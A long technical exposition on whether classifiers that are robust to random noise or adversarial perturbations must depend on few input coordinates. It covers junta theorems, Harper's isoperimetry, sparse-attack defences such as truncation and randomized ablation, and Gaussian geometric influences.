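The case I = 1 also shows how loose the bound can be. A balanced function with a total influence of exactly 1 has all its weight on single bits and is therefore a dictator or its negation. If the total influence is slightly above 1, the function is still close to a dictator or its negation, by the theorem of Friedgut, Kalai and Naor. That theorem is informative at any image size, but a useful image classifier is unlikely to have a total influence that close to 1, because its answers would then be nearly determined by one pixel.

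Bourgain's theorem is no more useful at this accuracy. We again set the constants to 1 and ignore the o(1). A balanced function has a noise sensitivity of at least δ, so it can meet the theorem's condition only if ε√δ is at least δ, which means that δ is at most ε². For ε = 0.05, the noise rate must be 0.0025 or less, and the bound on the junta's size is then at least 2^400. The bound can drop below 150,528 only if ε exceeds 0.24, when the junta may disagree with the classifier on about a quarter of inputs, compared with half for a constant function.

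Even the bound for halfspaces is vacuous here. Its stricter condition requires δ to be below ε⁴, or about 0.000006, and the junta may then have about 9 × 10^11 coordinates. At the same δ and ε, the polynomial bound is a large improvement on the exponential one, but much of that improvement disappears once the function has to be balanced.

These figures show that we cannot use the theorems to prove that a particular stable classifier needs few coordinates. It may still need few, because the figures depend on hidden constants and on the worst function in each class. The bounds do not depend on n, but this becomes useful only on much longer inputs. On a string of a billion bits, with I = 1, ε = 0.05 and the constant again set to 1, Friedgut's theorem would let us ignore 99.9% of the bits and still predict the output correctly on 95% of strings.

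## Adversaries who change a few coordinates: robustness requires using many

The junta theorems concern functions that withstand random noise, but a robust classifier has to withstand changes that an adversary chooses. For an ℓ0 adversary on the uniform cube, a balanced classifier can withstand r flips on most inputs only if it depends on many more than r bits. This is nearly the reverse of what we would conclude by arguing that a classifier that survives the worst small change also survives random noise, and is therefore close to a junta.

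### How to flip any junta

Let f be a non-constant k-junta, and let J be the set of at most k coordinates that determine its output. For any input x, there is an input z with the other label, because f is not constant. The adversary copies the values of z on J into x. The altered input agrees with z on J, so f gives it the label of z. This attack changes at most k coordinates and works on every x, so the boundary volume of f at an ℓ0 budget of k is 1. The proof holds for any input distribution, and for pixels as well as bits.

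A similar attack works on functions that are only close to a junta. Suppose that a balanced function f on the uniform cube agrees with a k-junta on 95% of strings. The adversary overwrites the junta's bits with a random pattern for which the junta returns the other label. The original string is uniformly random and the altered string is nearly so, so f agrees with the junta on both strings except in about 11% of cases. The adversary therefore changes the output of f on at least 88% of strings by flipping at most k bits.

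### Majority against a dictator

In a majority vote among 10,001 random bits, the typical margin is about 67 votes. Each flip reduces the margin by two, so the adversary needs about 34 flips to change the label of a typical input. Ten flips are enough for only about 16% of inputs. The table gives the boundary volume of several functions at four budgets.

| Function | 1 flip | 10 flips | 34 flips | 100 flips |
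|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity, 10,001 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tribes, 7,100 bits | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of 101 bits | 16% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of 10,001 bits | 1.6% | 16% | 50% | 95% |

Majority, the most robust function in the table, is far from any small junta. Even the best junta on a quarter of its bits disagrees with it on a third of inputs. But using many coordinates is not enough for robustness, as parity and tribes show.

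### Where the chain breaks

The first step in the argument holds if the adversary can flip somewhat more bits than random noise usually does. At a noise rate of δ = r/(2n), the noise sensitivity is at most the boundary volume at budget r plus the probability that the noise flips more than r bits. For r = 10, that probability is about 1.4%.

The second step in the argument is Bourgain's theorem, which is also sound but requires a noise sensitivity slightly below ε√δ. To use it, we would need a balanced function whose boundary volume at budget r is below ε√(r/(2n)). Harper's 1966 theorem implies that no such function exists.

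Harper's theorem identifies the sets of strings that grow least when we add every string within r flips. They are the Hamming balls, each of which consists of all strings within some distance of a central string. For odd n, the strings on which majority returns +1 form a Hamming ball around the all-(+1) string, and this ball contains exactly half of the cube. Now let f be any other balanced function. When we expand its −1 side by r flips, the expansion takes in at least as many +1 strings as it would for majority. The same holds with the labels exchanged. Majority therefore has the smallest boundary volume of all balanced functions, at every budget. On a long string this gives

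boundary volume of f ≥ 2Φ(2r/√n) − 1 ≈ 1.6 r/√n

where Φ is the distribution function of a standard Gaussian variable and the approximation holds when r is well below √n.

The chain requires a boundary volume below about 0.7ε√(r/n), but Harper's bound is about 2.3√r/ε times this threshold, and that factor exceeds 1 for every budget. When r is comparable to √n or larger, the approximation no longer applies, but the boundary volume is then close to 1 and the threshold is still below ε. For n = 10,001, r = 10 and ε = 0.05, Bourgain's theorem requires a noise sensitivity below about 0.001, but robustness cannot guarantee a value below about 0.17.

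The noise sensitivity of a robust function can still fall below ε√δ at noise rates far below 1/n, because most strings then stay unchanged. But the theorem then allows a junta on 2^O(1/δ) bits, which is more than n, so it doesn't limit how many bits the function uses.

Among balanced functions, dictators, which use one coordinate, are thus the most stable under random noise, while majority, which uses all of them, is the most robust against the adversary.

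Harper's theorem also gives a lower bound on how many coordinates a robust function must use. A balanced k-junta is a balanced function of only k bits, so its boundary volume is at least about 1.6r/√k. To keep the boundary volume below β, the function must therefore depend on at least about 2.5(r/β)² bits. For example, if a balanced function keeps its label on 84% of inputs when any ten bits are flipped, it must depend on roughly 10,000 bits.

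### The ceiling for every classifier

An adversary who can flip about √n bits can defeat even the majority classifier, and no classifier does much better. Diochnos and colleagues applied Harper's theorem, in a form due to Nigmatullin, to the set of strings that a classifier gets wrong. If that set has probability 1%, about 1.17√n flips raise the error to 50%, and about 2.34√n raise it to 99%. For 10,000 bits, that means 117 and 234 flips. The result holds for any classifier and any true labelling, as long as the bits are uniform. It uses their preferred definition of adversarial risk, so it concerns errors, whereas the bound above concerns changes of label.

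The √n ceiling also applies when input coordinates are independent draws from any one distribution between 0 and 1. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) uses a theorem of Talagrand that covers this case. For a balanced classifier, the theorem implies that an adversary allowed to alter 2√n pixels (56 in an image of 784) can change the label of at least 92% of inputs. The ceiling need not apply to real images, because their pixels are not independent and carry much of the same information.

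A classifier that makes no errors has no error set for the adversary to reach, so the ceiling of Diochnos and colleagues does not limit it. But learning such a classifier from examples is difficult. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem for monotone conjunctions, which return +1 only if every bit in some chosen set is +1. Suppose the true rule is one of two conjunctions, A and B, on separate sets of 40 bits each. A random string satisfies each conjunction with probability 2^−40, so a million labelled examples will almost certainly all be negative and give no information about which conjunction is the true rule.

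An adversary who can change up to 20 bits can exploit this. In more than half of all strings, at least 20 of B's 40 bits are already +1. She sets the rest to +1, which gives a string that B accepts and A almost certainly rejects. Any classifier the learner produces must be wrong on this string under one of the two possible rules. So for at least one of the rules, she can make the classifier err on more than a quarter of strings.

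In general, the threshold is a budget of order log n. Below it, polynomially many examples in n are enough to learn conjunctions robustly, for uniform bits and for other distributions in which neighbouring strings have similar probabilities. If the budget grows faster than log n, no polynomial number of examples is enough under the uniform distribution. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, strengthened this by showing that the number of examples must grow at least exponentially with the budget. This bound applies to every class of functions that contains the conjunctions, including linear classifiers.

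These results limit what a learner can find but do not imply that a robust classifier must use many coordinates. They use the same definition of error as Diochnos and colleagues, under which even a dictator has no adversarial risk if it is the true rule.

### Thinly spread influence

Majority does well by giving no bit much influence, but a function with even smaller influences does worse. In *Concentration on the Boolean hypercube via pathwise stochastic analysis*, Eldan and Gross (2019) proved that if every influence in a balanced function is within a constant factor of the Kahn–Kalai–Linial minimum, then a constant fraction of the inputs labelled +1, and of those labelled −1, have a pivotal bit. The fraction of all inputs with a pivotal bit is the boundary volume at a budget of one flip.

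In tribes on 7,100 bits, for example, each bit has only about an eighth of the influence of a bit in majority on 10,001 bits. But an adversary can change the output on 85% of inputs by flipping one well-chosen bit. When the output is −1, some block of ten nearly always has just one bit that is not +1, and flipping that bit changes the output. When the output is +1, usually only one block is all +1, and flipping any bit in it changes the output.

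A more general inequality in the same work explains the difference. Eldan and Gross proved a conjecture of Talagrand about the average square root of the number of pivotal bits. If we combine it with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it gives, for balanced f and some constant c > 0,

boundary volume at one flip ≥ c · log(2 + e/Σ Infᵢ²) / I

where Infᵢ is the influence of bit i and I is the total influence. A function with low total influence therefore has a large boundary, and more so if its influences are small. Friedgut's theorem treats low total influence as a sign of simplicity, but against this adversary it is a weakness. Majority has a high total influence, but its pivotal bits are crowded onto so few inputs that nearly all the others are safe from a single flip.

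### Coalitions chosen in advance

Researchers who study voting and distributed computing often use a weaker adversary, who must choose which coordinates to control before seeing the input. Ben-Or and Linial introduced this setting in the 1980s for groups of computers that must agree on a random coin toss even though some may cheat. A function is resilient to coalitions of size r if, for every fixed set of r bits, the remaining bits nearly always determine the output.

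Choosing which bits to flip after seeing the input, rather than before, helps an adversary modestly against majority and much more against tribes. For majority, ten bits fixed in advance can decide the output on about 8% of inputs, compared with 16% for ten bits chosen after seeing the input. For tribes, any single fixed bit is pivotal on 0.1% of inputs, while a single bit chosen to suit the input can change the output on 85%.

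The number of corrupted inputs a function can tolerate also depends on whether the attacker chooses which ones to corrupt before or after seeing them all. In 1993, Ajtai and Linial constructed a function that resists all coalitions somewhat smaller than n/(log n)², which for long strings is far more than √n. But by Harper's theorem, an adversary who sees the input first needs only about √n flips to change the output of any balanced function on most inputs, including Ajtai and Linial's. A junta fails in both settings, because the few coordinates it depends on form a coalition that controls its output.

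### Truncation

Majority has a second advantage: each input gets only one vote. Neural networks don't limit a pixel's effect in this way, and in a weighted sum of the inputs, one extreme value can outweigh all the rest. According to Pal and colleagues, Su and colleagues showed in 2019 that changing a single pixel badly degrades many leading image classifiers, even though these networks receive every pixel.

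Beliaev, Delgosha and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, limit this effect by truncation. Their classifier multiplies each input by its weight, sorts the products, discards the k largest and k smallest, and adds up the rest. Suppose the products are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an adversary changes the 5 to −1,000. The ordinary sum falls from 15 to −990, but with k = 1 the truncated sum falls only from 9 to 6.

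Truncation works only for classifiers that use many coordinates. If at most k weights are non-zero, the classifier discards every non-zero product, and the sum is always zero.

Beliaev and colleagues also analysed a model in which the two classes produce Gaussian inputs with opposite means and independent coordinates. They scale the problem so that the best classifier errs on about 16% of inputs when there is no attack. If m of the d coordinates carry equal shares of the signal, an adversary who may change about √m · log d coordinates can make any classifier do little better than guessing. This limit on robustness rises with the number of informative coordinates, much as it does for majority. With the best choice of weights, truncated linear classifiers tolerate as many changes as any classifier can, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d.

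The evidence for neural networks comes from attacks. In an earlier version of the work, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) combined truncation at k = 10 with adversarial training and let the attacker choose pixel values far outside the normal range. The table shows accuracy after an attack that could query the network 5,000 times per image. CIFAR is a dataset of small colour photographs.

| Network | No attack | 3 pixels changed | 8 pixels changed |
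|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training only | 98.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, with truncation | 98.7% | 93.0% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR, adversarial training only | 87.7% | 39.7% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR, with truncation | 87.3% | 67.8% | 53.1% |

Truncation clearly helps, but these figures are upper bounds on the true robustness. On MNIST with eight changed pixels, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 58.8% when the attacker's query limit rose from 300 to 5,000, and a longer search might lower it further. The 2024 version used a stronger attack on 12 pixels, with 10,000 queries and five restarts, and kept pixel values within the normal range. The best accuracies under this attack were 50% on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR, measured on 100 images each. Beliaev and colleagues did not design an attack specifically against truncation, and they concede that an attacker who knows the weights could choose changes that defeat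 it.

### Proofs for individual images

A verifier can prove that no attack within the budget succeeds on a given image, but this takes a lot of computation because of the number of cases. There are about 16 billion ways to choose four pixels out of 784, and each chosen pixel can take any value. Most verifiers that scale to larger networks propagate linear bounds through the layers, which suits convex sets of perturbations, but the set of images that differ from a given one in a few pixels is not convex.

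*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) derives the smallest convex set that contains all of these images and shows how to compute exact linear bounds over it. The method sped up the leading $\ell_0$ verifier by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07 on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16. *FocusBranch* (2026) applies branch-and-bound search to the same problem. These tools certify existing networks but do not make them more robust.

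### Voting over random subsets of pixels

Randomized ablation produces a classifier whose robustness can be proved. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) train a network to classify images using only k randomly chosen pixels. A special code distinguishes the missing pixels from black ones. To classify a new image, they draw many random sets of k pixels, run the network on each, and return the most common label.

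The proof is short. Suppose an adversary changes ρ of the d pixels. A vote can change only if its random set contains at least one of them, which happens with probability

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of d. The share of votes for any label therefore changes by at most Δ. If the leading label has more than ½ + Δ of the votes, it still has a majority after the attack. In practice the classifier estimates the shares from a finite sample of votes, so the certificate holds with a chosen high probability.

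On MNIST, with 45 of 784 pixels per vote, the classifier is about 97% accurate, and the median image is certified against any change to 8 pixels. For ρ = 8, Δ is about 0.38, so the right label needs about 88% of the votes. Even a unanimous vote could not certify more than 11 pixels at this setting, because Δ exceeds one half at 12. Using fewer pixels per vote would raise this limit, which is roughly 0.7d/k, but would make the votes less accurate. With five pixels per vote, accuracy falls to about 32%.

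Each vote thus uses few coordinates, while the classifier as a whole can use all of them, and this combination makes it robust. If every vote used the same 45 pixels, the classifier would be a 45-junta, and an adversary could change its label on any image by repainting at most those 45 pixels.

On ImageNet photographs, Levine and Feizi certified robustness to changes in a median of 16 pixels. A concurrent method that replaced pixels with random values, instead of removing them, certified a median of 1 on ImageNet and 4 on MNIST. When Levine and Feizi attacked their MNIST classifier instead of bounding its votes, the median image withstood changes to as many as 31 pixels, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence.

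Beliaev and colleagues list ablation among the defences that fail when pixel values may leave the normal range, but they could not test it under that condition. The proof above does not restrict the new values, so the certificate should still hold.

Later work improved the certificates more than the principle behind them. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) derived a nearly optimal guarantee for the same voting scheme, and *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still ranked randomized ablation as the leading certified ℓ0 defence. Pal and colleagues object that voting over so many subsets takes a lot of computation. Their alternative, Box-NN, gives each class a set of boxes, each of which specifies a range of allowed values for every pixel. They report better certificates than earlier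 methods on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

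## Adversaries who shift every coordinate slightly: when robustness does imply few coordinates

The linear classifiers that are robust to small shifts in every coordinate are the opposite kind from those that are robust to an adversary who rewrites a few coordinates. A linear classifier is robust to small shifts only if relatively few of its coordinates nearly determine the label. The same holds for classifiers in general, but only in a weak form, because the number of coordinates can be enormous. A small shift cannot flip a bit, so this section replaces the Boolean cube with inputs that have n independent standard Gaussian coordinates. From here on, ε is the adversary's budget and η is the fraction of inputs on which a junta may disagree with the classifier.

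### The halfspace calculation

Consider a halfspace that returns the sign of w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The weighted sum is then itself a standard Gaussian variable, Z. An ℓ∞ adversary moves the sum furthest by shifting every coordinate by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This changes the sum by ε‖w‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ2 adversary does best by moving in the direction of w, which changes the sum by ε. The boundary volumes are therefore

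ℓ∞: Pr[ |Z| ≤ ε‖w‖₁ ] = 2Φ(ε‖w‖₁) − 1

ℓ2: Pr[ |Z| ≤ ε ] = 2Φ(ε) − 1

The ℓ1 norm is 1 if a single coordinate has all the weight, and √n if all n coordinates have equal weight. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the ℓ∞ boundary volume is about 0.8% for one coordinate and 68% for equal weights. With equal weights, each shift moves the sum by 0.0001, but together the 10,000 shifts move it by 1, a full standard deviation. The ℓ2 boundary volume is 0.8% for both classifiers.

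A small ℓ1 norm means that a few weights make up most of the vector. Write L for ‖w‖₁, and let S be the sum of the k largest absolute weights. Each remaining weight is at most S/k, and the remaining weights add up to L − S, so their squares add up to at most S(L − S)/k. This is never more than L²/(4k). If we drop these weights and call their combined squared weight τ², the sign of the shortened sum disagrees with the original with probability arcsin(τ)/π. The halfspace is therefore η-close to a junta on

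k = L² / (4 sin²(πη))

coordinates, rounded up. For example, if the ℓ∞ boundary volume is 5% at ε = 0.01, then L is about 6.3, and 402 of the 10,000 coordinates are enough to predict the label on 95% of inputs. For small values, k is roughly 0.04(β/(εη))², where β is the boundary volume. Unlike the exponential bounds for Boolean functions, this one is small enough to be informative.

The converse is false, because a halfspace can be close to a junta without being robust. Suppose x₁ has 99% of the squared weight, and the other 9,999 coordinates share the remaining 1% equally. This halfspace agrees with the sign of x₁ on 97% of inputs, but its ℓ1 norm is 11 and its boundary volume is 8.8%, eleven times that of the sign of x₁ alone. The many tiny weights rarely change the label on unperturbed inputs, but they let an adversary who shifts every coordinate slightly change the weighted sum by much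 more. This is one reason to expect adversarial training to shrink them.

No balanced classifier is more robust against the ℓ∞ adversary than the sign of one coordinate. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality of Sudakov, Tsirelson and Borell, halfspaces grow least among sets of equal Gaussian measure when enlarged by a Euclidean distance ε, so every balanced classifier has an ℓ2 boundary volume of at least 2Φ(ε) − 1. The ℓ∞ adversary can make every change of Euclidean length ε, so the same lower bound applies, and a single-coordinate classifier attains it. On the Boolean cube with an adversary who flips bits, Harper's theorem showed that majority is the most robust balanced classifier.

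### Geometric influences

To go beyond halfspaces, we need a version of influence for continuous inputs. Keller, Mossel and Sen (2009) introduced one in *Geometric influences*. Let A be the region that the classifier labels +1. Fixing all coordinates except the i-th at random values leaves a line, part of which lies in A. Extending that part by a small distance r at each end increases its probability. The geometric influence Iᵢ is the limit of this increase divided by r as r shrinks to zero, averaged over the random values. In ordinary cases, it equals the sum of the Gaussian densities at the points where the label changes along the line, averaged over lines.

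For a halfspace through the origin with unit normal vector w, the geometric influence Iᵢ of coordinate i is |wᵢ|/√(2π), so the total geometric influence is about 0.4‖w‖₁. With n = 10,000, the total is about 0.4 if the halfspace depends on only one coordinate and about 40 if it weights all coordinates equally.

Keller and colleagues proved that for a monotone region, the total geometric influence equals the rate at which the region's probability grows as we enlarge it by a small ℓ∞ distance r. A region is monotone if raising coordinates can only move inputs into it, or can only move them out. The adversary's best attack is to shift every coordinate in the same direction by the full budget. If she shifts them one at a time by r, the i-th shift adds about r·Iᵢ to the probability, where Iᵢ is the geometric influence of coordinate i. Inputs on both sides of the boundary are at risk, so for a very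 small budget ε, the boundary volume is about 2ε times the total geometric influence.

The same proof works for convex regions, but the identity can fail for other regions. For example, if A is the set of points whose coordinates are all rational, every geometric influence is zero, yet every input lies arbitrarily close to A.

### The junta theorem for Gaussian inputs

Keller and colleagues' counterpart of Friedgut's theorem assumes that A is monotone and measures it by a weighted sum of influences:

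s = Σ Iᵢ √(−log Iᵢ)

A then agrees, on all but a fraction η of inputs, with a region that depends on at most exp(c₂s/η) coordinates, where c₂ is a universal constant. The square root gives extra weight to small influences, so s can be large even when the plain total is modest. If c₂ were 1, the bound for the sign of x₁ at η = 0.05 would be about 2,100 coordinates, although that classifier uses only one.

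Without monotonicity, they proved only the weaker result that a decision tree of depth at most exp(c₃s/η²) approximates A. A decision tree reads one coordinate at a time and uses the values it has read to choose the next. The depth therefore limits how many coordinates the tree reads on any one input, but not how many it reads across all inputs.

A box classifier shows why the theorem needs the extra factor. It returns +1 when no coordinate exceeds a threshold a, chosen to make the two labels equally likely. For n = 10,000 coordinates, a is about 3.81, the total geometric influence is only 1.4, and the ℓ∞ boundary volume at ε = 0.01 is 2.8%. The box is nearly as robust as a single coordinate and far more robust than the equal-weight halfspace, yet it depends equally on all the coordinates.

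It is also far from any small junta. A junta that depends on only a fraction q of the coordinates ignores whether any of the others exceeds the threshold, so its error is at least 2^(−q) − ½. To match the classifier on 95% of inputs, it must use at least 86% of the coordinates. A halfspace with the same boundary volume can be approximated to that accuracy using at most 127 coordinates. So with 10,000 coordinates, even a boundary volume below 3% doesn't by itself imply that a classifier uses few of them.

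The box is about as robust as such a symmetric classifier can be. Call a classifier transitive if some group of permutations of the coordinates leaves it unchanged and can move any coordinate to the place of any other. A greyscale image classifier would be transitive if sliding the image in any direction, with wraparound at the edges, never changed its label. Keller and colleagues proved that if such a classifier returns +1 with probability t, its ℓ∞ boundary grows at a rate of at least

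c·t(1 − t)·√(log n)

for a universal constant c > 0. The bound follows from their version of the Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem, which says that some coordinate has a geometric influence of at least c·t(1 − t)·√(log n)/n. In a transitive classifier all n influences are equal, so we can multiply by n. *Perimeters, uniform enlargement and high dimensions* (2014) explains how to drop one of the assumptions on the input distribution, that the logarithm of its density is concave.

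Keller and colleagues showed that for a monotone transitive classifier, adding the same number to every coordinate can raise the probability of one label from δ to 1 − δ, and that a number of order log(1/2δ)/√(log n) is enough. Since √(log n) grows very slowly, the most robust transitive classifiers, such as the box, are less robust than a single coordinate by only a modest factor at realistic input sizes. Others, such as the equal-weight halfspace, do far worse. Even for the box, the gap in percentage points is much wider at larger budgets. With 10,000 coordinates and ε = 0.5, its boundary volume is 91%, compared with 38% for a single coordinate.

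They describe a statistical counterpart of this weakness. A test based on the average of n observations can detect a change of order 1/√n in their common mean, while a test based on the maximum needs a change of order 1/√(log n). The average and the equal-weight halfspace both respond to a tiny shift shared by all the coordinates, which makes the average the more powerful test and the halfspace easier to attack.

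Bouyrie (2017), in *An unified approach to the Junta theorem for discrete and continuous models*, removed the requirement of monotonicity and replaced the weighted sum s with the plain total. His theorem also covers functions with any real values, whose influences are the averages of the absolute partial derivatives. The inputs may have any product distribution whose density is e^(−v) in each coordinate, with the second derivative of v above a fixed positive number. For a function f with total influence I and finite average square, the printed theorem gives a function g with E|f − g| ≤ η that depends on at most

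exp( O( (I/(ρη²)) · |log( η²ρ/(I‖f‖₂) )| ) )

coordinates. Here ‖f‖₂ is the root mean square of f, and ρ is a constant of the input distribution, equal to 1 for the standard Gaussian.

The exponent should contain I² instead of I. Bouyrie first smooths f by averaging it over noisy copies of the input, then averages out every coordinate with a small influence. Smoothing for a time t changes f by at most 2√t·I on average, so t must be of order η²/I², and the number of coordinates left is exponential in 1/t. The boxes confirm the need for I². Their total influence grows like √(log n), so the number of coordinates they need is exponential in I², which exceeds the printed bound when n is large.

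### From an infinitesimal budget to a real one

These theorems use the rate at which the boundary volume grows as ε increases from zero, but a real adversary has a fixed budget. A classifier whose boundary has wrinkles much finer than ε could have a huge total geometric influence even if its boundary volume at ε is small. The following derivation, which neither paper contains, avoids this problem by smoothing the boundary over a distance ε.

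1. Let β be the ℓ∞ boundary volume at budget ε. The inputs at risk carry either the label −1 or the label +1, and one of these groups has probability at most β/2. Suppose it is the inputs labelled −1. They form a strip around the region A.
2. Let g be 1 on A, fall in proportion to the ℓ∞ distance from A, and reach 0 at distance ε. Since g changes by at most 1/ε per unit of ℓ∞ distance, its absolute partial derivatives add up to at most 1/ε at any point. They are zero outside the strip, so the total influence of g is at most β/(2ε).
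3. Bouyrie's theorem applies to g because it allows real values. It gives a function h of a limited number of coordinates with E|g − h| ≤ η/2.
4. Label an input +1 if h exceeds ½, and −1 otherwise. Outside the strip, this can be wrong only where g and h differ by at least ½, which happens on at most a fraction η of inputs. The strip adds at most β/2 to the error.

The classifier is therefore (η + β/2)-close to a junta whose size depends on β/ε and η but not on n. If the classifier is monotone, we can also choose a level set of g, the region where g exceeds some fixed value. The total geometric influences of these level sets average at most β/(2ε), so at least one of them also has a small boundary in the infinitesimal sense.

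This answers the question about the ℓ∞ adversary for independent Gaussian coordinates, but the bound is useless at ordinary sizes. With β = 5%, ε = 0.01 and η = 0.05, the total influence of g is at most 2.5, and Step 3 applies the corrected theorem with an error of η/2 = 0.025. If we set the hidden constants to 1 and ignore the logarithm, the theorem allows e^10,000 coordinates, compared with 402 in the halfspace calculation. The derivation also relies on the Gaussian distribution, and data with gaps between their values can behave quite differently. Keller and colleagues consider dependent coordinates the most challenging extension, since it is unclear even how to define the influences.

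### Euclidean perturbations and low degree

Robustness to an ℓ2 adversary does not imply that a classifier uses few coordinates, because rotating the classifier changes which coordinates it uses but not its ℓ2 boundary volume. The table compares four balanced classifiers at n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01. The ball classifier returns +1 if the Euclidean length of the input is below the median length.

| Classifier | Coordinates used | ℓ∞ boundary volume | ℓ2 boundary volume |
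|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of one coordinate | 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Sign of the sum | 10,000 | 68% | 0.8% |
| Box | 10,000 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Ball | 10,000 | 74% | 1.1% |

The ball is nearly as robust to the ℓ2 adversary as any balanced classifier can be, although it uses every coordinate and even every direction. The box is robust to the ℓ∞ adversary because its faces are perpendicular to the coordinate axes. A random rotation would raise its total geometric influence from 1.4 to about 112 but leave its ℓ2 boundary volume at 2.8%. Keller and colleagues proved that, for any convex region whose boundary meets a mild smoothness condition, the total geometric influence after a random rotation is on average of order √n or more.

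Random noise is also the same in every direction. Let y be a noisy copy of a Gaussian input x, such that each pair xᵢ, yᵢ has correlation ρ and different coordinates are independent. Borell proved that among all regions with a given probability, halfspaces are the most likely to contain both x and y, regardless of their direction. Mossel and Neeman's *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* showed that only halfspaces achieve this maximum, and that a balanced region which nearly achieves it must be close to a halfspace, with bounds that don't depend on n.

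On the cube, the most noise-stable balanced functions are dictators and their negations, which depend on only one coordinate. With Gaussian inputs, the most stable balanced functions depend on a single direction, but that direction may involve every coordinate.

Geometric influences show how random noise differs from the ℓ∞ adversary. *Geometric Influences II* (Keller, Mossel and Sen, 2012) proves a Gaussian counterpart of Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm's theorem on noise sensitivity. If the sum of the squared influences tends to zero as n grows, then for any fixed amount of noise, the label before the noise eventually becomes useless for predicting the label after it. A balanced halfspace has a sum of squares of 1/(2π), or about 0.16, whatever its direction, while its plain sum ranges from 0.4 to 0.4√n depending on the direction. The box has a small plain sum, but its sum of squares is about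 0.0002 at n = 10,000.

Degree is a better measure of simplicity for the ℓ2 adversary. Any function with a finite average square is a sum of polynomial parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, called Hermite parts. Gaussian noise with correlation ρ multiplies the part of degree k by ρ^k, the counterpart of the Fourier formula on the cube. A rotation turns a polynomial of degree k into another of degree k, so the weight at each degree stays the same.

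The Gaussian surface area Γ links this to robustness. It is the limit of the ℓ2 boundary volume divided by 2ε as ε tends to zero. An inequality of Ledoux, which Bouyrie also uses, implies that noise with ρ = e^(−t) changes the label with probability at most 2√t·Γ. Setting t = 1/D shows that at most about 6.3Γ/√D of the classifier's squared weight is in the parts of degree above D. A classifier with a small surface area is therefore close to a polynomial of low degree, which may still involve every coordinate.

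Replacing few coordinates with few directions does not give a general theorem, because the ball's surface area stays bounded as n grows, yet the ball depends on every direction equally. In *Convex Influences*, De, Nadimpalli and Servedio (2021) defined a new notion of influence for symmetric convex regions and proved a version of the Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem for it. They obtained only partial results towards a version of Friedgut's junta theorem.

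### Random noise rarely finds the worst perturbation

Stability under random noise is poor evidence of robustness for continuous inputs. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether each coordinate moves up or down by 0.01. In the equal-weight halfspace with 10,000 coordinates, most of these shifts cancel, and the label changes on 0.3% of inputs. If an adversary chooses the directions instead, the label changes on 68%. For a classifier that uses a single coordinate, the two figures are 0.4% and 0.8%. Judged by random noise alone, the equal-weight halfspace would therefore seem slightly more robust than the single-coordinate classifier.

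The gap is just as wide for Euclidean perturbations. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) considered an input at distance ε from a flat decision boundary and drew noise uniformly from a ball around the input. They proved that the probability of crossing the boundary is exponentially small in the number of coordinates, because nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary. For a CIFAR image with 3,072 colour values, the chance is about one in 70 million per draw even if the ball's radius is ten times ε.

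They then tested this on networks trained to separate two image classes. On CIFAR, a gradient-based attack fooled the typical network on 90% of test images. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations with lengths up to a set multiple of the smallest attack they had found. At least one draw changed the label on only 0.17% of the images with noise up to twice the attack's length, 2.6% with noise up to five times, and 41% with noise up to ten times. The attack fooled ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, on 94% of images, and noise up to ten times the attack's length changed the label on 2.5% of those.

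The flat-boundary model explains why noise fails at short distances but overstates how often it fails at longer ones. It predicts that 2,000 draws at ten times the attack's length would succeed on about 0.003% of the CIFAR images. Noise succeeds more often than that, so the real boundaries cannot be flat over such distances. Sutton and colleagues also found that the gap between noise and attacks depends on typical inputs being some distance from the boundary. If that distance tends to zero as the number of coordinates grows, random noise crosses the boundary with a probability that doesn't vanish. Adding noise during training did little for adversarial robustness on CIFAR and reduced accuracy substantially.

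### Turning noise stability into robustness

If the noise is much larger than the adversary's budget, we can still alter a classifier f with low noise sensitivity to make it robust. Lange and Vasilyan do this with a "local corrector", which estimates how often random noise around an input x changes f's label and reverses the label if this happens too often.

Let the noise have standard deviation 5ε in every coordinate, and let p(x) be the probability that the noise changes the label of x. The corrected classifier g reverses f's label wherever p(x) exceeds 0.8.

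1. Take an input x with p(x) below 0.1. More than 90% of its noisy copies have the label f(x), and g keeps that label.
2. Let x′ be any point within Euclidean distance ε of x. The two clouds of noisy copies have centres only a fifth of a standard deviation apart, so they coincide except for about 8% of their probability. At least 82% of the noisy copies of x′ therefore have the label f(x).
3. If f gives x′ the other label, then p(x′) is at least 0.82, and g reverses it to f(x). If f gives x′ the label f(x), then p(x′) is at most 0.18, and g leaves it alone. So g gives f(x) to every point within reach of x.
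4. The noise sensitivity of f is the average of p(x), so p(x) is 0.1 or more on at most ten times that fraction of inputs.

The ℓ2 boundary volume of g is therefore at most ten times the noise sensitivity of f at this noise level. The noise moves an input by about 5ε√n, which is 500 times the adversary's budget when n = 10,000. Noise that moves an input no farther than the budget would not guarantee this bound.

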